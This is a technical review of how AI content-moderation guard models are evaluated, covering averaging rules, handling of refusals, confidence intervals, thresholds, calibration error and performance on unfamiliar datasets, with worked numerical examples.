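Most guard papers summarise their results in one average over several test sets. Liu and colleagues weight each set by its number of items, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* does the same for ResponseGuard. Wang and colleagues weight all sets equally.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose vision-language model, on six sets of responses. The scores are F1 in percent.

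| Test set | Items | Llama Guard 3 Vision | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL-Eval | 3,282 | 41.4 | 52.8 |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 2,000 | 41.7 | 64.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,768 | 56.5 | 29.8 |
| HarmBench | 602 | 81.0 | 62.1 |
| XSTest | 446 | 81.1 | 31.4 |
| **Average weighted by size** | | **54.0** | **56.5** |
| **Unweighted average** | | **61.1** | **52.4** |

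Qwen scores higher on the three largest test sets, which hold three-quarters of the items, and Llama Guard 3 Vision scores higher on the three smallest. Qwen therefore leads by 2.5 points when the average weights each set by its size, but Llama Guard 3 Vision leads by almost nine points when every set counts equally.

ResponseGuard's lead on responses is much smaller. Its weighted average is 77.31%, against 77.14% for GuardReasoner-VL-3B-Eco, a version of the reasoning guard trained to write less. With equal weights, GuardReasoner-VL-3B-Eco leads by 80.0% to 79.7%. ResponseGuard stays ahead of the standard 3B reasoning guard under both weightings, but by only 0.1 points with equal weights. It seems fair to describe ResponseGuard as about as accurate as these two guards and far faster.

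Neither rule closely reflects real traffic. The size of a dataset mostly reflects how much material its builders could collect, so weighting by size lets that amount affect the ranking. In Liu and colleagues' request tests, the two sets with images hold 48% of all the items, and text-only guards scored zero on both. Equal weights would have reduced the effect of those zeros, raising WildGuard's average from 40.2% to 65.0%. But equal weights also make the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests count as much as the 3,282 items in SPA-VL-Eval, and they give small unsafe-only sets a large influence. Researchers can help readers most by publishing the score and size for every set, as Liu and colleagues did, so that readers can apply weights that suit their own product.

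### Refusals and unclear answers

Every metric described so far requires the guard to return a verdict. General-purpose models used as guards sometimes refuse to classify an item, or reply without answering the question. An evaluator has to turn that reply into a label or leave the item out.

Suppose a test has 400 unsafe and 600 safe items. A model refuses to classify 60 of the unsafe items and 20 of the safe ones. Among the rest, it flags 250 unsafe items and 60 safe ones.

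| Treatment of refusals | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as "unsafe" | 77.5% | 13.3% | 0.785 |
| Count as "safe" | 62.5% | 10.0% | 0.704 |
| Leave the items out | 73.5% | 10.3% | 0.769 |

The model's replies are identical in all three rows, but its F1 varies by eight points. Leaving the items out also changes the test set, which would raise the score of a model that refuses the hardest items.

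On UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe", as Meta did in its test, because they took a refusal to mean that the image had triggered the model's own safeguards. This rule makes sense if the operator would block any item the model refuses to classify. It is less suitable for comparing how well models recognise harm, since a refusal may reflect a provider's caution about a topic. It is unclear how much of GPT-4o's 48.5% FPR on Meta's requests came from refusals, so the gap between GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3 Vision is hard to interpret.

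On UnsafeBench, the open vision-language model InstructBLIP occasionally described a picture without classifying it as safe or unsafe. Qu and colleagues trained a small language model to sort all the free-text answers into safe, unsafe and uncertain, then assigned the uncertain ones to safe or unsafe at random. Only about 0.1% of predictions were uncertain, so the random assignment can hardly have affected the results. If 10% had been uncertain, it would have pulled recall and FPR towards 50% and made the score vary between runs.

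The wording of the prompt mattered far more. Qu and colleagues gave each model three prompts per image and took the majority verdict. GPT-4V's F1 was 0.61 when the prompt asked only for a classification, 0.68 when it included the category definitions, and 0.71 when it also told the model to forget its own definition of unsafe. The majority vote also scored 0.71, so testing with only the simplest prompt would have underrated GPT-4V by 0.10.

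### How much a score could vary by chance

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For recall, the uncertainty depends on the number of unsafe items, however large the whole set is. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it. If a guard catches a share p of n unsafe items, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

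| Unsafe items in the test | Interval if the guard catches all of them | Interval if it catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% to 100% | 38% to 96% |
| 20 | 84% to 100% | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | 71% to 87% |
| 500 | 99% to 100% | 76% to 83% |

A guard that misses two in every five unsafe items can still catch all of them in a test with only five. After Google relabelled part of UnsafeBench, few images still counted as dangerous. *ShieldGemma 2* reports a recall of 100% on them for Google's guard and 80% for both GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3, the general model on which Google built the guard. The paper does not give the number of images. If there were only five, the difference is one image. Even with 20, the confidence intervals for the two recall figures would overlap.

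The table also shows why evaluators use test sets with a high share of unsafe items. At 1% prevalence, they would have to label about 50,000 items to find 500 unsafe ones. An artificial mix is a sensible way to measure recall and FPR, which readers can use to calculate precision for their own traffic.

Estimating the FPR precisely also takes a large sample. If a guard had no false positives on the 550 benign controls in *Multi2AV-Safety*, the interval for its FPR would run from 0% to 0.7%. With an FPR of 0.7%, more than half of its flags would be wrong at 1% prevalence if its recall equaled Llama Guard 3 Vision's on requests.

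When two guards classify the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Items that both guards catch or both miss don't help to distinguish them, so the comparison depends on how many items only one guard catches.

For example, guard A catches 320 of 400 unsafe items and guard B catches 300. Their separate intervals, 76% to 84% and 71% to 79%, overlap, which might suggest that the difference is noise. But the answer depends on how the verdicts line up:

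| | Only A catches | Only B catches | Difference in recall, with 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards with similar errors | 30 | 10 | 5 points (2 to 8) | 0.002 |
| Guards with different errors | 80 | 60 | 5 points (−1 to 11) | 0.11 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, or 80 to 60. A is almost certainly better on this kind of item in the first row, but the same five-point lead in the second row could easily be chance.

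F1 has no equally simple test, because it combines errors on safe and unsafe items. The usual solution is a bootstrap, which draws a new set of the same size from the test items, with replacement, and computes both guards' F1 scores on it. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference between the scores varies. Items that share an image should stay together in each draw. VLGuard uses each harmless image twice, and Wang and colleagues generated up to 16 conversations from a single image. A guard that misreads the image may get all of those conversations wrong, so treating them as independent would make the confidence interval for the difference too narrow.

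## Thresholds and calibration

Many guards reach a verdict by comparing a score with a threshold that the evaluator or operator chooses. Two teams can therefore run the same guard on the same items and publish different recall, false-positive rate (FPR) and F1.

### From two words to a score

Before ShieldGemma 2 writes "Yes" or "No", it assigns a probability to every word it could write next. *ShieldGemma 2* gives a formula that turns two of those probabilities into a score:

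score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of a word, T is a temperature and α is a smoothing constant. Google's team does not give its values for T and α, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.30, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words.

- With T = 1 and α = 0, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30) = 0.67.
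- With T = 2 and α = 0, each probability becomes its square root, and the score is 0.775 / (0.775 + 0.548) = 0.59. A higher temperature moves scores towards 0.5.
- With T = 1 and α = 0.1, the score is 0.70 / 1.10 = 0.64.

Smoothing matters most when neither word is likely. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "No" 0.01, the score is 0.67 without smoothing but only 0.52 with α = 0.1. This can change how images rank. An image with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 ranks below the first image without smoothing (0.55 against 0.67) but above it with smoothing (0.54 against 0.52).

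ResponseGuard measures how closely its internal representation of the conversation matches two "safe" and four "harmful" reference vectors learned in training. It then converts the difference between the safe and harmful matches into a probability of harm.

SafeAtlas Guard estimates a probability for each of its five safety levels, numbered 1 to 5, and averages the levels weighted by those probabilities. Its score is 25 × (average level − 1), which ranges from 0 to 100. An item whose average level is 3 scores 50. The score measures severity, so a score of 50 does not mean that half of such items are unsafe.

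### Moving the threshold

Suppose a guard scores ten images, five unsafe and five safe. Lowering the threshold one image at a time traces the precision-recall curve. The table omits the three lowest-scoring images, which are all safe.

| Threshold | Image added | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Unsafe | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.91 | Unsafe | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0% |
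| 0.84 | Safe | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.72 | Unsafe | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 20% |
| 0.55 | Unsafe | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.46 | Safe | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 40% |
| 0.38 | Unsafe | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall, but it can raise or lower precision. F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.38, where the guard flags two of the five safe images. An operator who can accept a false positive rate of at most 20% would choose 0.55, and one who can accept no false positives would choose 0.91 and catch only two unsafe images.

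F1 tends to favour low thresholds. Flagging an extra group of items raises F1 whenever the share of unsafe items in the group is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.80, flagging a group raises F1 even if only 41% of its items are unsafe. If a guard's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the maximum F1, so it is never above 0.5. Tuning for F1 will usually produce more false positives than an operator would want.

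### Thresholds in published comparisons

Google's team applied "optimal thresholds" to ShieldGemma 2 and to its base model, Gemma 3. Taking the "Yes" or "No" answer directly would have lowered ShieldGemma 2's F1 by 0.8%. That is much less than its lead over the other models on Google's internal test, so the thresholds do not explain why it came first. The team does not say which data it used to choose the thresholds. If it used the test images, the published F1 is the highest the guard could have achieved on those images at any threshold.

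The comparison puts GPT-4o mini and LlavaGuard at a disadvantage because Google didn't tune their thresholds. Both caught every violent image in Google's test but had only about 40% precision, as one would expect if their thresholds were too low. Google also reports how far both models trail ShieldGemma 2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, so it presumably had scores for them and could have tuned their thresholds too.

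Wang and colleagues set a separate threshold for their SafeAtlas Guard on each test, choosing the one with the best F1 on the test's official validation split, or on their own validation data if the test had no such split. They used each rival guard's native decision rule.

SafeAtlas Guard uses thresholds chosen on validation data, which is sound practice, but they vary widely between tests. The threshold is 20 for seven of the 11 external tests and 65 for the OpenAI Moderation test. An item on the second level, "safe leaning disputed", scores about 25, so the guard flags it at a threshold of 20. At 65, the guard lets through even items on the middle level. In effect, SafeAtlas Guard applied different standards of harm to different tests, which its rivals could not do.

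An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests how much tuning the thresholds helped. Their guards trained on all five levels averaged an F1 of about 78% when the written level served as the verdict. Using a continuous score computed from the same models' word probabilities raised the average to between 79.6% and 80.9%, a gain of about two points without further training. SafeAtlas Guard's 8B version leads the best rival by 4.4 points on the same average, so tuned thresholds may account for almost half of its lead. Some rivals would have gained less from tuning, because their scores leave little room for it.

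### Strict and loose readings

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial", works like a threshold with two settings. The strict setting counts it as unsafe, and the loose setting counts it as safe. Wang and colleagues tested both. The last two columns show the higher of Qwen3Guard's two scores and the F1 of the 8B SafeAtlas Guard.

| Text test set | Strict F1 | Loose F1 | Better of the two | SafeAtlas Guard 8B |
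|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench prompts | 99.5 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.2 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 76.6 |
| HarmBench responses | 86.7 | 86.1 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 64.3 | 69.9 | 72.4 |
| **Average** | **81.1** | **82.5** | **84.2** | **83.7** |

SafeAtlas Guard beats Qwen3Guard under either reading if Qwen3Guard uses the same reading on every test. Qwen3Guard would come first if it could use its better reading on each test. Choosing the reading after seeing the test results is too generous to Qwen3Guard, but validation data would probably have identified the better reading on OpenAI Moderation and SafeRLHF, where the gaps between readings are large. Even with the worse reading on both HarmBench sets and the better one elsewhere, Qwen3Guard would average 83.9%. Wang and colleagues deserve credit for publishing both readings, since most papers would have reported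 only one.

A third approach is to use the same threshold for every guard. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared text guards at a threshold of 0.5, arguing that operators often don't know what share of their traffic is unsafe and so cannot tune the threshold well. Their own LLaDA-Guard had the best average F1, 84.9% against 82.8% for the 8B Qwen3Guard. But Qwen3Guard ranked items better, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% against 92.7%.

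Qwen3Guard's F1 on OpenAI Moderation was 68.5% in that comparison, almost the same as its strict score in Wang and colleagues' test, so the 0.5 threshold probably had much the same effect as the strict reading. Using the loose score of 80.8% on that one test set would raise Qwen3Guard's average to about 84.8% and nearly eliminate LLaDA-Guard's lead.

A fixed threshold can make a guard look useless even when it ranks items well. ShieldGemma 2 reuses the score formula of the original ShieldGemma, a text guard. On SafeRLHF, the 2B version of the original had an area under the curve of 90.9% but an F1 of only 26.2%. Nearly all of its scores for unsafe items must have been below the threshold of 0.5.

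Evaluators can fairly compare guards by their native rules to measure how they work out of the box. To measure how well the guards could work, evaluators should use the same validation data to set a threshold for every guard that produces scores. Tuning only one guard makes the comparison unsuitable for either purpose. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by also reporting the area under the curve, or recall at a stated false positive rate.

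### How finely a score can rank items

A guard's score from 0 to 100 is less precise than the scale suggests. Wang and colleagues asked five people to compare 600 pairs of items and choose the riskier one or call them equal. When the guard's scores differed by less than 5 points, people agreed with its order on only 34.4% of pairs, chose the opposite order on 28.1%, and called the rest equal. Agreement rose to 86.8% for gaps of 15 to 30 points and 96.6% for gaps of at least 50. Moving a threshold from 20 to 25 therefore means little for any single item, although it can still change an average over thousands of items.

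Rewording a response can change a guard's score enough to change its verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested text guards on paraphrases of the same response. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard would block the second refusal.

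A guard's verdict can change when a response is paraphrased, even if the original score was far from the threshold. Across six guards, between 36% and 75% of the responses confidently classified as unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same guard classified as safe. For responses confidently classified as safe, the reversal rate was below 1%. The high figures may be based on few responses, since several are round numbers such as 50% and 75%. Testing more paraphrases also gives more chances for a reversal.

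### Expected calibration error

A guard is well calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match how often items are unsafe. For example, about 80% of the items it scores at 80% should be unsafe. An operator can then read a score as the probability that an item is unsafe.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. For a two-way verdict, the guard's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chose, so it is never below 0.5. The evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

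ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Take 100 verdicts in three bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 70 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.049 |

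The ECE is 7.9%. This guard is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals the gap between its overall average confidence (89.9%) and accuracy (82%).

A low ECE does not make a guard useful. If 30% of items are unsafe, a guard that gives every item a 30% chance of being unsafe has an ECE of zero and catches nothing. At the other extreme, a guard that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate.

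*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad test of guard calibration, covering nine text guards and 12 datasets. The guards were poorly calibrated, and the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% on requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on responses (MD-Judge). Several guards, including WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard, made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence.

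The averages on requests need care because two of the seven datasets contain only unsafe prompts. On such a set, perfect calibration means giving every prompt a 100% chance of harm, so a guard whose confidence levels are appropriate for mixed traffic will look badly calibrated. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 32.6% on SimpleSafetyTests, although it missed only 13 of the 100 prompts. Overconfidence could explain at most 13 points of that error, so the rest must come from correct verdicts given with low confidence.

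Excluding the two unsafe-only sets changes the ranking but not the general finding of poor calibration. WildGuard's average ECE rises from 14.4% to 18.1%, and NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard-Permissive then has the lowest, at 15.5%.

Text guards have improved only slightly since then. Lek and colleagues report an average ECE of 8.75% for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. LLaDA-Guard scores how well each label explains the text, while most guards only predict the label. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give paraphrases similar scores, which required no new safety labels and reduced ECE by up to 40%.

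### Temperature scaling

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling. The evaluator takes the log-odds of each probability, log(p / (1 − p)), divides them by the same number T, and converts the result back into a probability. A T above 1 makes predictions less confident. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.60 becomes 0.55, and 0.50 stays the same. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the labels in a validation set most likely.

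Temperature scaling divides each item's log-odds by a positive number T, so the ranking of items stays the same. The precision-recall curve, the recall at any given FPR, and all verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 also stay the same. Any other threshold has to be converted along with the scores. With T = 2, an operator who had been using a threshold of 0.80 would need to switch to 0.67 to keep flagging the same items.

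Temperature scaling works best when the validation data resemble the data the guard will see. Liu, Huang and colleagues first chose the temperature, T, on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. They then chose T on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data and tested it on WildGuardMix's test set. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) on that test set.

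| Guard and target | No scaling | T from XSTest | T from WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, requests | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2, requests | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, requests | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama Guard, responses | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama Guard 2, responses | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

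Fitting the temperature on another dataset barely improved calibration, and it made two of the six results worse. Using a hundred examples from the dataset being tested helped every time, but the expected calibration error (ECE) on requests was still at least 16%. One likely reason is that these guards are biased towards "safe". The first Llama Guard missed 60.9% of the unsafe WildGuardMix requests and flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. Temperature scaling moves scores towards 0.5 from both sides, so it cannot correct a bias in one direction.

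Contextual calibration adjusts a guard's probabilities without needing labels. The evaluator gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, and treats the resulting probabilities as the guard's built-in bias. Llama Guard 2 assigned a space a 98.9% probability of being "safe". Dividing out that bias has the same effect as lowering the threshold for "unsafe" from 0.5 to about 0.011. Llama Guard 2's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 30.3% to 14.8% on the unsafe HarmBench prompts but rose from 13.7% to 39.4% on OpenAI Moderation, which suggests that a blank input is a poor substitute for real examples.

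### Recall under a strict false-positive limit

Since most real traffic is harmless, an operator may first choose the highest acceptable FPR, say 1%, and then measure recall at that rate. The evaluator lowers the threshold until the guard flags 1% of the safe items, then calculates the share of unsafe items it flags. This requires a large sample of safe items and scores with enough distinct values to set the threshold precisely.

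In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Dongbin Na found that 99.8% of the scores from the reasoning guard GuardReasoner-VL-3B were at zero or one. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Suppose a guard assigns a score of 1 to 850 of 1,000 unsafe items and 100 of 1,000 safe items, and 0 to the rest. Its recall is 85% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. A 1% FPR limit allows only ten false positives, but no threshold can separate the 950 items that scored 1. The operator could flag a random tenth of them, but would then catch only about 85 unsafe items, cutting recall to about 8.5%.

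The written reasoning probably causes the ties. It settles the answer before the guard outputs its verdict, so the probability of the last word is close to one. Rounding may also contribute, since Na ran the models in a low-precision number format that rounds probabilities very close to one to exactly one. Computing log-odds at higher precision might separate some of the ties.

Generating the reasoning several times and using the share of "harmful" verdicts as the score would not help much here. When Na generated it five times for each item, two runs on the same text item disagreed only 2.5% of the time. At most about 6% of text items can therefore have had mixed verdicts, so nearly all the scores would be zero or one.

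*Reasoning's Razor*, an earlier study (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning improves accuracy but can reduce recall at strict false-positive limits, in both safety classification and hallucination detection. This makes it less likely that Na's result is peculiar to one guard. It also explains how a reasoning guard can have the highest F1 score and still be the wrong choice for an operator who can tolerate very few false alarms.

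However, the evidence against reasoning guards is incomplete. Na tested one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks and does not report ResponseGuard's recall at an FPR of 1%. A smooth score makes a strict threshold possible, but the guard may still miss most unsafe items at that threshold.

### ResponseGuard's calibration and the referral of uncertain cases

ResponseGuard had an ECE of 4.3%, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.5%. Both figures are much lower than those for the text guards above, although the datasets differ. Na trained ResponseGuard on the data released with GuardReasoner-VL and tested it on the same project's benchmarks, which probably lowered its ECE. He also does not say which data he used to choose the temperature. If he used the test items, 1.5% is too low an estimate.

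Na's other figures may explain why one temperature worked so well. ResponseGuard's average confidence was 89.5% on text and 83.5% on images, and its error rates were 15.3% and 20.1%. Weighting text and images to match the overall error rate of 17.2% gives an average confidence of about 87.1%, which is 4.3 points above the accuracy of 82.8%. That gap equals the ECE. If Na used the same items throughout, the guard was slightly overconfident at nearly every level of confidence, which is the kind of error temperature scaling can fix.

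Na also tested having the guard decide only the half of cases in which it is most confident and refer the rest to a person or a slower model. The error rate fell from 17.2% on all cases to 5.5% on the cases the guard kept, and this remaining error was higher on images than on text. Per 1,000 cases, the guard makes 172 errors without referral. With referral, it makes about 28 errors in the 500 cases it keeps, and the other 144 cases it would have got wrong are among the 500 it refers.

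This is a good result, since referring a random half would have left the error rate at 17.2%. But few operators could have people review half of their traffic, so results for referring 5% or 10% would be more useful. The error rate also combines missed harm with false alarms, and an operator would want to know how much unsafe content remains in the cases the guard doesn't refer.

Na credits calibration for this result, but referral depends only on how the guard ranks cases by confidence. Temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking, so the guard would refer the same half of cases before and after scaling. Calibration helps when an operator wants a rule with a predictable outcome, such as referring every case with more than a 10% chance of error. If nearly all of a guard's scores are at zero or one, an operator can't reliably use that rule or pick out the least confident half.

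The choice of threshold also depends on how an operator runs the guard. When ResponseGuard screened answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before the end, but it also stopped 28.5% of harmless ones. Each sentence checked adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 2% per check and the checks were independent, the guard would stop 26% of harmless 15-sentence answers. An operator therefore cannot expect a threshold chosen in tests on complete answers to give the same FPR in sentence-by-sentence use.

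### When prevalence or policy changes

A probability of harm depends partly on how common harm is, so a guard that is well calibrated on a test set can be badly calibrated on real traffic. Suppose its probabilities are accurate on a test set in which 40% of items are unsafe, and it then moves to traffic in which 1% are unsafe. If safe and unsafe items otherwise look the same as before, the odds of harm at every score shrink by the same factor:

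(0.01 / 0.99) / (0.40 / 0.60) = 0.015

| Guard's score | Chance of harm on the test set | Chance of harm in the new traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.5% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 5.7% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 60% |

LLaDA-Guard's formula assumes equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. If its scores were accurate under that assumption, an item scoring 0.90 would have about an 8% chance of being unsafe in a dataset where 1% of items are unsafe.

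An operator who knows the new prevalence can correct the scores by multiplying each item's odds by the same factor. The ranking does not change, and neither do recall and FPR at a given threshold, so a threshold that gives an FPR of 1% will still do so if the safe items are of the same kind. The threshold with the best F1 will move, because F1 depends on prevalence.

A policy change is harder to correct for because it affects some kinds of content more than others. Suppose 100 images each score 0.90, and 90 of them are unsafe under the old policy. If 40 of those 90 show mild violence and a new policy permits it, only 50 of the 100 are still unsafe. The proportion of unsafe images among sexual images with the same score hasn't changed, so no single temperature or shift in the odds can correct the scores for both groups. The ranking is also wrong, because permitted violence still scores above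 some prohibited content.

Guards that take the policy as input should adapt somewhat to a new policy, but changing the text also shifts their operating point. Under its own policy, LlavaGuard flagged practically every image in Google's test for dangerous content. With Google's policy and prompt, it caught 89.6% of the unsafe images, and its precision implies it flagged about 39% of the safe ones. An operator who rewrites a policy should therefore label a new sample under it and choose the threshold again, preferably separately for each harm category.

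## Results on datasets the guard was not built on

An operator's traffic is, in effect, a dataset that the guard's developers never saw. Generalization across datasets is how much of its accuracy a guard keeps on such data. Developers usually train a guard on most of one pool of data and test it on the rest. This test is a weak measure of generalization because its items come from the same sources as the training items and were labeled in the same way.

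A guard can score worse on a new dataset for four reasons. The images may be in a new style, such as paintings for a guard trained on photographs. The subjects may be new, such as forged documents for a guard trained on weapons and nudity. The annotators may have followed different labelling rules. The evaluator may also use the guard to judge something different, such as images alone when it was trained to judge requests. New styles and subjects test whether the guard recognises harm, but with different labelling rules, the guard may apply its own policy correctly and still score worse.

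Test designs differ in how well they separate these causes.

| Test design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of one dataset | Individual items only | Sources, label rules, target |
| Edited copies of the same images | Style | Subject, label, target |
| Second image source, same annotators | Style, and usually subjects | Label rules, target |
| New questions, same labelling process | Subjects and images | Label rules, target |
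| Two labels on one conversation | Target | Image and question |
| A whole dataset kept out of training | Possibly everything | Nothing for certain |

The new dataset may also be harder, or contain a different share of unsafe items, which changes F1 by itself. Running a second guard that was trained on neither dataset helps to check for this. If its F1 also drops by 15 points, most of the first guard's drop probably has nothing to do with its training.

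### Web images and generated images

UnsafeBench, first posted in 2024, changed the image source and kept the annotators and policy the same. Qu and colleagues compared web images with AI-generated ones from Lexica, most of them made with Stable Diffusion. They tested small image classifiers and three general vision-language models. These are the F1 scores on sexual content:

| Classifier | Images it was trained on | Web images | Generated images | Change |
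|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | None listed | 0.833 | 0.727 | −0.106 |
| NSFW_Detector | Web images | 0.783 | 0.678 | −0.105 |
| NudeNet | Web images | 0.650 | 0.596 | −0.054 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 | +0.123 |
| GPT-4V | General | 0.866 | 0.827 | −0.039 |
| InstructBLIP | General | 0.796 | 0.757 | −0.039 |
| LLaVA | General | 0.674 | 0.866 | +0.192 |

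Stable Diffusion's filter, which compares each picture with 20 sensitive concepts, did worse on generated images than on web images, even though it was built to screen generated ones. MultiHeaded, which was trained on 800 generated images, did better on generated images than on web images. This is consistent with classifiers doing best on the kind of image they were trained on. But LLaVA had an even larger advantage on generated images without any such training, so the training images cannot fully explain the difference.

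The two sources also differ in subject matter. Q16, a classifier trained on real-world images rated for morality, scored lower on generated images in five harm categories and higher in four. GPT-4V's score on deception fell from 0.827 on real-world images to 0.422 on generated ones, while its score on political content rose from 0.605 to 0.909. A difference in style alone is unlikely to cause such shifts in both directions. The same search terms probably return quite different images on Lexica and on the web.

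The share of unsafe images also differs, at 36% for the web images and 44% for the generated ones, so the F1 of a classifier that flagged everything would rise from 0.53 on the web images to 0.61 on the generated ones. InstructBLIP's overall F1 rose by a similar amount, from 0.520 to 0.589, and was below the flag-everything score on both sets.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe classifiers that predate the current guards and were tested on images from early generators.

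### Oil paintings and grids

To find the cause of the errors, Qu and colleagues sorted the misclassified images into clusters of similar pictures. The generated images among them often had an artistic style or a grid layout of four or nine small pictures.

They then tested both features directly, starting with 20 sexual and 20 violent web images that the relevant classifiers had identified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and also made 2×2, 3×3 and 4×4 grid versions. After checking by hand for edits that had changed the content, they kept 17 originals and their 153 variants. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Q16 generally got worse as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids grew larger.

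This is a much better test of style than the comparison of sources because the subject stays the same, but the sample is small. Each strength or grid size has at most 17 images, and probably about half that for each classifier, since Q16 was chosen for violence and the other two for nudity. If a classifier still caught 12 of 17 images after an edit, the 95% interval for its recall would be 47% to 87%.

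The selection also exaggerates the effect. The test used only originals that the classifier had got right, so its accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Some of those correct verdicts must have been close calls that almost any edit would have reversed. Including originals that the classifier had missed would have shown how many verdicts changed from wrong to right. The test supports the claim that style matters, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much.

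### PerspectiveVision on five outside datasets

Qu and colleagues also built a classifier, PerspectiveVision, by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench. They tested it on the other 20% and on five outside datasets, alongside GPT-4V and two simpler methods that adapt CLIP, an image-and-text model. One, linear probing, trains a small classifier on CLIP's image features. The other, prompt learning, tunes the text descriptions that CLIP compares with each image.

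| Test set (F1) | PerspectiveVision | GPT-4V | CLIP, linear probing | CLIP, prompt learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench test split | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.859 | 0.687 |
| SMID | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.365 | 0.623 |
| MultiHeaded's training set | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.654 | 0.500 |
| NudeNet's training set | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm images | 0.948 | 0.924 | 0.801 | 0.971 |
| Violent behaviour images | 0.908 | 0.921 | 0.740 | 0.931 |
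| **Published average of the five** | **0.836** | **0.830** | **0.752** | **0.802** |
| **Simple average of the five** | **0.815** | **0.789** | **0.703** | **0.802** |

The last two rows should match, but they match only for prompt learning. PerspectiveVision still comes first on the simple averages. Its lead over GPT-4V grows from 0.006 to 0.026, but prompt learning moves into second place, 0.013 behind. Linear probing has the best score on UnsafeBench's own test split and the worst average elsewhere, so a developer who chose a method by its score on the usual random split would have picked the one that generalized least.

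The averages are also inflated, because three of the five datasets appear to contain only unsafe images, and on such sets F1 depends only on recall. PerspectiveVision caught about 97% of the 1,800 pornographic pictures in the NudeNet sample, 90% of the 594 pictures of scars and hangings in the self-harm set, and 83% of the 132 pictures in the violence set.

On the two mixed datasets, PerspectiveVision's average F1 is 0.62, down from 0.84 on UnsafeBench. GPT-4V, which was not trained on UnsafeBench, also falls, from 0.72 to 0.55, so most of PerspectiveVision's drop probably comes from the datasets themselves. SMID in particular has quite different label rules. Its images count as unsafe if people gave them a low moral score, and the researchers left out images with middling scores. PerspectiveVision's lead over GPT-4V shrinks from 0.13 to 0.06, and this decrease is a fairer estimate of how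 much of the benefit of its training was lost on unfamiliar data.

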